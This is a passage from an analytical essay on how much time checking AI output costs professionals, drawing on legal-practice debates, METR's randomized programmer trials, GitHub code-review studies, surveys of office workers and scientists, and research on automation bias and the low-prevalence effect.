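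His strongest objection is that Yuvaraj lumps different kinds of legal work together and gives lawyers who never go to court only one paragraph in 28 pages. Error rates and checking times vary greatly between tasks. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested four models on six kinds of document work in regulated finance. The models extracted fixed fields from fund documents without error, but were right only about 80 percent of the time when reconciling an account balance with a list of transactions. Ahuja concludes that a tool is worth using even if someone reviews all its output, provided that checking takes much less effort than producing, as it does for extracted fields. The tool is not worth using for work that is mostly judgement, because checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding.

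Law Journal Newsletters (2026) instead distinguishes tasks by their stakes, with verification taking little effort for low-stakes tasks and a lot for core legal work. This conflates the effort a thorough check takes with the need for one. A low-stakes document may take just as long to check thoroughly as a high-stakes one, but a lawyer has less reason to do so.

A lawyer with more than three decades in practice replied to the critic in Slaw's comments. He argued that ruling out an invented case can take a long time, because there is no case to find, and that lawyers must also check for anything the tool left out. Citation lookups have weakened his first point, but his second still holds. Yuvaraj's argument is strongest on omissions, because looking for them often means doing the research again.

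Much of the argument also depends on the word "exhaustively", and not every professional rule requires exhaustive checking. Williams quotes a 2024 American Bar Association ethics opinion under which the appropriate amount of verification depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may verify less if earlier testing gives her a reasonable basis for relying on the results, which in the formula means good evidence that p is low. Williams complains that such evidence hardly exists for legal work, so for now few lawyers could defend a lighter check on that ground.

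Yuvaraj's stronger claim is that verification grows to match each gain in efficiency. In the formula, a faster draft does not by itself lengthen the check. His reason is that mistakes do more damage as lawyers trust AI more, which would raise L and so justify a longer check. On Lijo's assumptions, raising L from 10 hours to 100 would extend the specialist's best check from 36 minutes to about 158. Drafting and checking would then take about 168 minutes, which is closer to the 240 minutes needed by hand but still less.

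The paradox probably holds for legal research that a court will rely on, particularly where an omission could decide the case, but it is too strong as a general claim about legal practice.

### When reviewers are the bottleneck

If a model takes ten minutes to write a draft, a faster model can save the specialist at most those ten minutes. The task takes her four hours by hand, so if she still spends an hour checking, she can work at most four times as fast with the model, however good it is. If checking takes 200 minutes, she can work at most 1.2 times as fast.

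Advertised speed gains often don't reflect this limit. OpenAI announced that the most advanced AI models could do the tasks in *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, roughly 100 times faster than experts. The paper also calculates the speedup after adding the time an expert needs to review each output and redo the failures. Lijo reports that this reduces the speedup for GPT-5 to between 1.12 and 1.39 times. Even this overstates the gain in one respect, because the calculation leaves out losses from errors the expert misses.

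Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the point to the whole economy. For each task, they compare the cost of automation with a human wage, and the cost of verifying the result with the most anyone would pay to verify it. Computing power and recorded knowledge lower the cost of automation. The cost of verification depends on experts' wages and experience, and on how long it takes to learn the true outcome. As production becomes cheap, the amount of work people can trust comes to depend on how much they can verify.

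Experienced reviewers check faster, but Catalini and colleagues warn that their pay may rise more than their speed. The table above doesn't account for this because it counts everyone's minutes equally. If the foreign adviser's time costs twice as much as the accountant's, an hour of checking costs as much as 120 minutes of the accountant's own time. With a ten-hour loss, the check is worth only 71.4 minutes.

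Their theoretical model goes too far in treating unverified AI work as adding nothing to production. In the table, an unchecked memo with a 20 percent chance of error still costs less than half as much as one written by hand, because the loss from an error is small. Unverified work can be worth having if its errors are rare enough or the losses they cause are small enough.

The number of documents multiplied by the time each one needs cannot exceed the hours that reviewers have (Naito 2026, *Flow-by-Flow*). A specialist with 30 hours a week can give an hour each to 30 memos. At the rates used above, about 1.8 of them will go out with an error she missed. If 60 memos arrive, she has half an hour for each, and on Lijo's assumptions her detection rate falls from 70 to about 45 percent. Doubling the volume then more than triples the number of memos that go out with a missed error, to about 6.6.

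Patent offices provide some evidence that reviewers become less careful when they have less time. Naito cites research on examiners whose promotions cut the hours they could spend on each application. These examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. In December 2025, the Japanese patent office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

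Naito calculates that if the workload grows by 30 percent a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. But his argument applies to institutions that must accept whatever people submit, such as courts and patent offices, and not to the accountant, who can turn clients away.

### Passing the check to someone else

Someone other than the person who decides whether to check often bears part or all of the loss, which the calculation so far has not considered. Suppose the specialist bears half of the 600-minute loss and her client bears the rest. Skipping the check now takes 70 minutes of her time on average and making it takes 100.6, so she has a reason to skip it and save about half an hour at her client's expense. For the two of them together, skipping it still takes more time, 130 minutes compared with 118.6.

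A time study that stops when the author hands over the document would miss the later loss and record only a gain of about 73 minutes, the average time she saved on checking and repairs. Lijo illustrates the mistake with two analysts who get the same AI draft of a one-page brief. One spends 34 minutes on it and corrects two wrong figures, while the other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst has saved 28 minutes only if nobody else has to deal with the wrong figures later.

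*AI Debt* (2026) compares this with technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that create repair work later. It argues that this work often falls to someone other than the person who took the shortcut. Judges, teachers, managers and clients have to check, correct or reject work that its author never verified.

The recipient may also have to check work that was already sound, because she cannot tell whether the sender checked it. If the accountant sends a memo to five colleagues and each spends an hour checking it, they spend five hours in total, when one hour of checking and a reliable note recording it could have been enough.

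Checking is a particularly heavy burden for courts. According to *Who Checks the Citations?*, that burden is growing because courts receive more filings and each filing contains more citations. Opposing lawyers do some of the checking. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, the Oxford researcher Carl Benedikt Frey describes an emergency motion by the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that contained fabricated citations (Social Europe, 2026). The firm's own review missed the errors, and opposing counsel found them.

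People without lawyers may have nobody who can check AI legal advice for them. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analysed 153 accounts by Reddit users who had taken legal advice from AI. A few users compared several models or asked other users to assess the advice before acting on it. Most accounts mentioned no verification.

Leaving the check to the recipient can also be sensible. A specialist who receives the accountant's memo may find errors in an hour that the accountant would never find, and opposing lawyers read each other's citations anyway. This is fair if the recipient knows that nobody has checked the work, has time to check it and is paid for doing so. It becomes a problem when the document is so polished that the recipient assumes the sender has already checked it.

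Penalties can make the sender bear some of the loss. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers now check AI-generated briefs because sanctions, malpractice claims and damage to their reputations make skipping the check worse for them than doing it. But a penalty requires someone to discover the error, and nobody may have a reason to look for an exemption that the accountant's memo missed. She may then never bear the loss caused by skipping the check.

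## What has been measured about time spent checking

Researchers have timed professionals working with and without AI and counted how often anyone reviews its output. Checking reduces the time AI saves and has sometimes helped eliminate the savings, but the net effect on time differs between tasks and has changed from year to year. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where shared projects record who proposed a change, who commented on it and when.

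### A trial in which AI made programmers slower

The most direct test of the dilemma's third premise comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 programmers 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. A typical task took two hours. A simulated coin flip decided whether the programmers could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were then among the strongest models.

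The programmers listed their tasks and estimated how long each would take before the coin flip, so AI couldn't influence which tasks they chose. The researchers used the estimates to correct for one group of tasks being harder than the other. Tasks took 34 percent longer with AI in a simple comparison of averages, but 19 percent longer after the correction, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent.

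The recorded time included checking the AI's output and making any changes a colleague asked for afterwards. These projects rarely accept flawed code, so the programmers had to reach much the same standard with or without AI. The trial therefore measured how long checked work took, although it left out the time the colleague spent reviewing.

The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, and the programmer thought it had taken about 80. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting reductions of 39 and 38 percent. The programmers could leave the AI off, but people who think a tool is saving them time have no reason to stop using it.

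### How much of the slowdown was checking

The researchers also watched recordings of the programmers' screens and labelled the programmers' activity about every ten seconds. When AI was available, the programmers spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, and 4 percent waiting for it. On the 119-minute task, that is about 11 minutes of checking and 5 of waiting.

If the checking had taken no time and nothing else had changed, the task would still have taken about 108 minutes, 8 more than without AI. This is a rough estimate, because the 9 percent comes from 44 recorded tasks and some of the time spent testing AI code probably fell under other labels. But it suggests that reviewing and cleaning up caused only part of the slowdown. Becker and colleagues do not estimate how much each cause contributed, and their time records are not enough to work it out, because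 AI also reduced the time spent writing code and looking things up.

They considered 20 possible causes and found evidence for five:

- The programmers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it when it didn't help.
- They knew their projects very well, which left AI less to add.
- The projects were large and complicated, and the programmers reported that AI did worse on such code.
- The AI's output was unreliable.
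- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay.

Unreliable output adds checking time that the 9 percent may not fully reflect. The programmers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Three quarters of them said they read every line of AI code, and all of them said they had to modify it. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before he threw the code away and did the work by hand. The formula in the previous section assumes a single draft, but these programmers often read a draft, rejected it and asked for another, so they spent time on drafting and checking more than once.

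AI slowed the programmers down more on the kinds of task they knew best. On unfamiliar work it could help a lot, and one programmer estimated that a job with a tool he had never used would have taken him three more hours without AI. The foreign tax lawyer is like these programmers on familiar tasks, since she can check the memo but may gain little from it. The accountant could gain much more, but she cannot check the memo the way a programmer can check unfamiliar code, by running it to see whether it works and then having an expert colleague review it.

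### The second trial and the tasks it missed

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, when many programmers were already using agents, AI systems that carry out a whole task by themselves. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported results from 57 programmers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had also taken part in the first trial.

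| Group | Start of data collection | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | February 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 returning programmers | August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so on these figures alone AI may have made no difference to either group. But METR (2026) thinks the true saving is probably larger, because the people and tasks that would have shown the biggest savings tended to be missing from the experiment.

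Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave them less reason to accept that condition. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Some left tasks unfinished when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of his no-AI tasks.

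A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5 percent of the time on seven of them and 80 percent on the other three. If she submits all ten to the trial, the measured average saving will be 27.5 percent. If she holds back the three with the largest savings because she would hate to do them by hand, it will be 5 percent.

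The real bias is probably smaller than that, since METR believes only a minority of programmers and tasks were missing. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and found a saving of 6 percent overall, but 12 percent on tasks where programmers had expected AI to help substantially. That supports METR's explanation, because programmers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help. The reanalysis can't show how much time AI would have saved on the missing tasks.

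The first trial may have had the same problem to a lesser degree. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he hadn't submitted tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. So the 19 percent slowdown may also be too pessimistic an estimate for the programmers' work as a whole.

METR found other problems that are harder to correct for. Programmers who ran an agent on one task while working on another had trouble saying how long either had taken. Some also said the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they used AI. METR concludes that AI probably saved programmers more time in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much more.

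### Later measurements

As AI improves, this kind of trial becomes harder to run, because fewer people will agree to work without AI and the comparison tasks take longer. Researchers can instead ask people how much time they save. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. That would mean taking 67 percent less time, a far larger saving than either trial measured.

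In the first trial, programmers overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. If the survey respondents made the same error, their real saving would be closer to 27 percent, but nobody knows whether they did. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier result, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. The sample is also weak, because only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded.

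The respondents claimed smaller gains when METR asked about the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. METR suggests that people use AI for tasks that otherwise wouldn't be worth their time. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, although her project hardly needs one. Mistakes in it may not matter much, so she can check it lightly. Some of the largest time savings may therefore come from work where the double-checking dilemma hardly arises.

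The newest experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, compared two AI models rather than AI with no AI. Participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer model, Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Participants could measure their progress by timing the program, so their work was unusually easy to check. The result suggests that better models can still save a lot of time on such tasks, but it provides little evidence about work that takes an expert to assess.

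### What the records of code review show

Trials measure how long people take but include few people, so researchers have also studied the public records of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. People propose changes to a project there by submitting pull requests, which others can comment on before a project member merges them into the code. AI agents now submit pull requests too.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular projects. Of these, 61 percent had no recorded review and 23 percent had reviews only from AI agents, which leaves 16 percent with visible human involvement.

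In projects where the researchers had pull requests from both agents and humans, 29 percent of the agents' and 35 percent of the humans' had no recorded review. People visibly took part in about 30 percent of each. This comparison doesn't suggest that people check AI's code less than human code. In the remaining projects, 74 percent of agents' pull requests had no recorded review, a figure calculated by subtracting the shared projects from the total. The overall figure of 61 percent therefore depends heavily on which projects are in the sample. Some of the remaining projects may belong to a single programmer who uses an agent as a personal tool, though Duma and colleagues didn't test this.

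A missing comment also doesn't mean that nobody read the change. A project member who reads a change carefully for ten minutes and approves it without comment can leave the same record as one who approves it unread. Duma and colleagues can't distinguish the two cases, so they count both as unreviewed.

A comment also doesn't prove that anyone checked the code. Duma and colleagues count "lgtm", short for "looks good to me", as human review. In the projects with both human and agent authors, about 26 percent of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix something, compared with under 2 percent for human-written code.

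Reviews by AI agents can be even less useful. Zhong, Noei and colleagues collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects for *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026). In 928 of them, an AI agent was the first to comment on code written by an agent, and in 94 percent of those it was reviewing its own work. Such a review isn't an independent check unless the agent also ran the code or tested it in some other way.

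Zhong and colleagues also found that AI-written code took human reviewers 11.8 percent more rounds of discussion than human-written code. This is some evidence that AI code takes more effort to review, but a round could last a minute or an hour. Reviewers may also ask for more changes when an agent will make them immediately.

### Whether people are reviewing less

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) looked only at pull requests that projects had merged. In mid-2025, more than half of those by AI agents had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the rate for human-written code, about 14 percent. Early users apparently trusted agents' work and then became more careful. However, the paper cites another study in which individual reviewers approved more of the agents' work and commented less over time.

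They also found that projects merged agents' pull requests several times faster than those written by people. Reviewers may have been careless, the changes may have been simpler, or the person who assigned the task may have been waiting for the result. The time between submission and merging includes nights, weekends and hours spent on other work, so it is a poor measure of how many minutes anyone spent checking.

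Agarwal and colleagues warn that reasonable choices in the analysis can reverse such findings. In 40.1 percent of cases, the only person who examined an agent's pull request was the programmer who had set the agent to work, while the corresponding figure for human-written code was 21.5 percent. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that programmer counts as a reviewer, but less if she counts as the author.

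If she ran the new code and compared its output with results she knew to be right, she made an independent check, even though she had requested the code herself. Reading only the agent's summary would not have been an independent check.

### Company figures on review time

Some figures on checking come from companies that sell software to employers. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes data from Faros AI, which sells tools for tracking software teams. By May 2026, the data covered 22,000 programmers and showed that individuals were still producing more with AI, but that review time, bugs and incidents had all grown several times faster than their output.

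These figures come from activity records, which makes them better than people's guesses. But comparing growth rates can mislead. If a programmer saves ten hours of writing a week and the weekly review time for her code doubles from one hour to two, the team still saves nine hours. Faros also studied its own customers without randomly assigning AI to anyone, and it has a commercial interest in problems that its products help managers find.

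Surveys that ask workers how many hours they spend checking AI are weaker evidence still. METR's first trial showed that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up, so there is little reason to trust their estimates of the hours spent on one part of the work. Such surveys often don't ask how long the same people used to spend checking human work. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether four hours a week of checking AI is extra work or replaced four hours of checking colleagues' drafts.

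Survey questions can also leave out much of the time that AI use takes up. *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (2026), a case study of one company's use of coding agents, asked employees how much time their own AI tools had saved or lost them. In their comments, 18 percent mentioned the time needed to verify the output, which sometimes exceeded the time saved. But the estimates of hours saved left out the time employees spent on AI material from colleagues.

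### Office work

Experiments on office work show that AI saves a lot of time, but the times they measure may include little checking. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases and brief reports. Those who could use ChatGPT finished in about 40 percent less time, and evaluators rated their work 18 percent higher in quality.

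This is good evidence about drafting, because the researchers assigned ChatGPT at random and other professionals graded the results without knowing who had used it. But no client relied on the documents, and a writer who missed a factual error lost little. An accountant who had to answer for every statement in a press release about a client's taxes would have to spend some of the saved time checking it. The experiment does not show how much, and it tested a version of ChatGPT that is now several generations old.

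The result is still consistent with METR's. Writing a short press release takes little background knowledge, and anyone can judge whether it reads well, while a change to a million-line codebase has to work with the rest of the code. AI can therefore save a lot of time on press releases but, at least in early 2025, slow down work on large codebases.

### Science

Scientists also report saving time. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They spent most of that time on more research. Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that nearly half said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing. The researchers also reported strong demand for ways to verify AI's output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages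 of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

The seven hours are the researchers' own estimate, so they have the same weakness as other self-reports. The study also isn't fully independent, because Google and Google DeepMind, which sell AI models, carried it out with MIT. The finding about backlogs is somewhat more credible because it is less flattering to the product.

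A backlog of hypotheses, however, is different from a pile of unchecked memos. A chemist may need weeks in a laboratory to test a compound, whether AI or a colleague proposed it. AI hasn't made the test take longer, but it has given her more ideas to test. In an interview with Gamble, Codreanu said discovery still depends on tasks that AI may not yet do well. A scientist with more good ideas than she can test may be better off, since she can choose the most promising. But if AI's ideas are no better than the ones she already had and she can't tell which are promising, they only add to the backlog.

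*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. After about a third of their requests, the scientists followed up by asking for clarification, checking or a revision, and they did so more often when the request required greater scientific expertise.

The scientists may have checked the other two thirds outside ChatGPT. A physicist can repeat a calculation on paper or look up a reference in the library, and neither would appear in ChatGPT's records. Some of the follow-up messages only asked the same model to look again, so they weren't independent checks. The records do suggest that scientists put more effort into following up when the work is harder, which is sensible if the model makes more mistakes on harder work.

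### Work that recipients have to check

Researchers at Stanford University and BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, popularised the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. For *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,150 full-time employees in the United States. Forty percent said they had received workslop in the past month, and they estimated that each instance took them almost two hours to deal with.

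The two-hour figure is a weak estimate for the same reasons as other survey figures, and also because respondents had to guess whether AI had written the documents. Some may have blamed AI for ordinary bad work. But the survey shows that many employees think they are spending time on checks and repairs that the sender should have made, and this time isn't counted in the sender's own estimate of what AI saved.

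Open-source projects face the same problem when strangers submit AI-written code they don't understand. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost*, surveyed 239 people with experience of code review. Most didn't reject AI-written code on principle. They were more willing to review it if the submitter explained the change, kept it small, had tested it and would take responsibility for it later. Rahman and colleagues call the work left to the reviewer when these things are missing "reviewability debt".

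Rahman and colleagues cite a study that found policies on AI in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. About three quarters of these policies required human involvement. Such rules may save reviewers time, but a project can't easily confirm that a person has read and tested the code. Another study they cite found that projects had merged 18 percent less of the work from one-time contributors than would otherwise have been expected. Honest newcomers may therefore have less of their work accepted because other people submit unchecked code.

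## What automation bias is, and whether it is a bias

A record of a review shows that someone looked at the work, but not whether she judged it for herself. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues examined this problem in a 1998 study of pilots who flew with computerised displays. They used the term "automation bias" for errors people make when they rely on a machine's output instead of looking for information themselves. These can be errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, or errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

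If the accountant's memo gives the wrong date for her client's purchase of the shares, and she uses it without checking the purchase contract in her files, she makes an error of commission. If the memo leaves out the client's move abroad halfway through the year, and she therefore never thinks about his residence, she makes an error of omission. Her failure to spot the foreign exemption comes from a lack of knowledge rather than automation bias, because she couldn't have found it without the model either.

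### Complacency, justified trust and haste

Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that usually works. A pilot who stops watching the gauges after hours of smooth automatic flight is complacent even if nothing goes wrong. Automation bias, by contrast, shows up in mistaken decisions. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, conclude that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

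Trusting a system can also be the right decision, even when it leads to an error. In the earlier calculation, using the memo unchecked took the least time when the model erred in 2 percent of memos and a missed error wasted ten hours. Someone who followed that policy would pass on about one bad memo in 50 and would have no reason to start checking.

Researchers who study human-AI teams call it over-reliance when a person accepts a wrong output and under-reliance when she rejects a right one. Appropriate reliance means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. These terms describe the result rather than the person's reasons, so someone who forwards 50 of a model's memos, one of them bad, has over-relied on the model in that one case, even if her policy was sensible.

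Haste can produce the same result, since a hurried reviewer may skim a colleague's memo just as quickly. To show that automation makes a difference, researchers have to compare people doing the same task with and without it.

### Errors in simulated cockpits

Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment that made this comparison. Eighty students flew a simple flight simulation, using a joystick to follow a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

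The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate. A student could check an instruction just by looking at another part of the screen.

| Average result per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
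| Missed events, out of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students without the aid almost never missed the six unannounced events, while students with the aid missed about 40 percent of them. Boredom or haste alone cannot explain that difference. The students with the aid also followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions, and all but one of them followed at least one.

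The aid still made the students more accurate overall. Students with the aid averaged 11.3 errors, and students without it averaged 16.3. But 6.4 of the 11.3 errors came from the 12 events on which the aid failed, and the students without it got nearly all of those events right.

On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability. They guessed 81 percent for announcing events and 82 percent for giving instructions, when it was 94 percent for both. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

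Skitka tested several remedies in a second experiment with 144 students. Adding a co-pilot did not reduce errors, although the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" next to each one. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

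A student who followed a wrong instruction might not have looked at the gauge, or might have looked and believed the aid anyway. Skitka tried to find out which by asking 70 other students to imagine an in-flight emergency. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down under 18 combinations of risk and stated reliability. Mosier, Palmer and Degani had simulated a similar emergency with pilots in 1992. Three quarters of the pilots with an automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with a quarter of those with a traditional checklist.

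In the written version, the average preference for the computer disappeared. On a scale from −1 for always following the gauges to +1 for always following the computer, the students averaged 0.01, though some leaned consistently towards the computer and others towards the gauges. A similar scenario about a car gave an average of −0.01. When the two sources differed in reliability, most students chose the more reliable one. Skitka concludes that people in the simulator mostly failed to look at the gauges, rather than looking at them and dismissing them.

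### Experts, training, workload and accountability

Professionals make the same errors as students in a laboratory, who have little at stake. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies, with a focus on healthcare. Most research found that decision-support systems improved performance overall, but wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent. For example, clinicians who would make 20 wrong decisions in 100 cases without advice would make about 25 with wrong advice.

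Automation bias is clearest when people give up their own correct answer. According to PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, Goddard and colleagues found that clinicians did this in 6 to 11 percent of cases. Skitka's students followed two thirds of the wrong instructions they were given, but they may never have looked at the gauges, whereas the clinicians had already worked out an answer.

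The evidence on whether experience reduces automation bias is mixed. Parasuraman and Manzey report that novices and experts alike show the bias, and that simple practice does not eliminate complacency. PSQH explains that people rely less on technology as they gain confidence in their own decisions, but familiarity with a system can lead clinicians to doubt their instincts and accept its mistakes. An experienced tax lawyer who has used the same model every day for a year may experience both effects.

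Parasuraman and Manzey also conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is compatible with that, since the students who learned about the errors still followed more than 40 percent of the wrong instructions. But training can reduce the bias, and Goddard and colleagues list it among the measures that help.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency mainly where other tasks competed for a person's attention, as the joystick did in Skitka's simulator. The accountant reading her memo has no such distraction. However, in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found automation bias in people who had only one task, usually a diagnosis, when the advice was complicated to check. The evidence is thin, because few of the studies they reviewed reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control group.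 In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of workload directly. Their participants made both kinds of error, but more complex tasks and interruptions made no difference.

Accountability is especially relevant to professionals who sign their work. Goddard and colleagues include it among the measures that can reduce automation bias, but when Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance, those pilots did not perform significantly better. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. However, the researchers found this pattern only after the experiment, and careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. Holding the accountant responsible for her memo may therefore do little by itself to make her check it.

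### Wrong suggestions in radiology

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gives some idea of how large the effect can be among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the experiment, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

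| Readers' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. But the drop in each row is probably larger than the harm done by bad advice, because correct suggestions may have raised the higher figures. The table does not show how well the readers would have done alone. They also gave the wrong rating to about a fifth of the mammograms that came with correct suggestions, so they were not simply copying.

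The researchers deliberately showed the radiologists ten correct suggestions first, which gave them some reason to trust the system. The experiment therefore cannot separate bias from reasonable trust. Also, 30 percent of the later suggestions were wrong, which is an unusually high error rate. Errors would probably be rarer in ordinary use, so they would have fewer chances to cause harm, but people may also find rare errors harder to notice.

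### Rare errors are easier to miss

Psychologists know this problem from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. People miss a target more often when it appears less often, which is called the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when 1 percent of the images did.

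Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect in a hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a breast cancer screening service, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later looked at all 100 in a session where cancer was common. The radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers in their daily work than in the later session, although the images were the same.

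Part of the explanation is that people become less willing to say that a target is there. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, reports that when targets are rare, searchers find fewer of them but also give fewer false alarms. They also look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there. These habits save time on the many images that contain nothing. They matter a great deal in practice because well under 1 percent of cancer screenings and baggage checks contain a target, as Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

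If the same thing happens with documents, a more accurate model's remaining errors will be harder to catch. Suppose a specialist reviews 1,000 memos from an older model and 1,000 from a newer one. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Memos with a material error | 200 | 20 |
| Share of those errors the specialist misses | 30% | 60% |
| Errors that reach a client | 60 | 12 |

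Her detection rate has fallen from 70 to 40 percent, yet clients receive 48 fewer bad memos. Someone who looked only at the detection rate would think the new model had made the work worse.

More errors will get through only if the share she misses grows by a larger factor than the model's error rate shrinks. If the newer model still made errors in 100 of the 1,000 memos and she missed 70 percent of those errors, 70 would reach a client. But if it made fewer than 60 errors, clients would be better off than before even if she caught none. This assumes all errors are equally harmful. If the newer model mostly eliminated wrong dates but still missed exemptions, the client's losses would fall by a smaller percentage than the number of errors.

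These experiments are only indirect evidence about reading a tax memo, which is very different from searching an X-ray. But they show that a low detection rate can have causes other than automation bias. People in Wolfe's experiment missed a larger share of targets when the targets were rare, even though nobody received automated advice.

### The case that over-reliance is a choice

Some over-reliance may come from people deciding that checking is not worth the effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting the right answer. If so, people should rely on the AI less when checking becomes easier or a correct answer becomes more valuable.

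They tested this in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80 percent of the time, close to the 83.5 percent that people scored alone in a pilot. Some participants also saw the AI's route. When the suggested exit was wrong, the route always passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the mistake.

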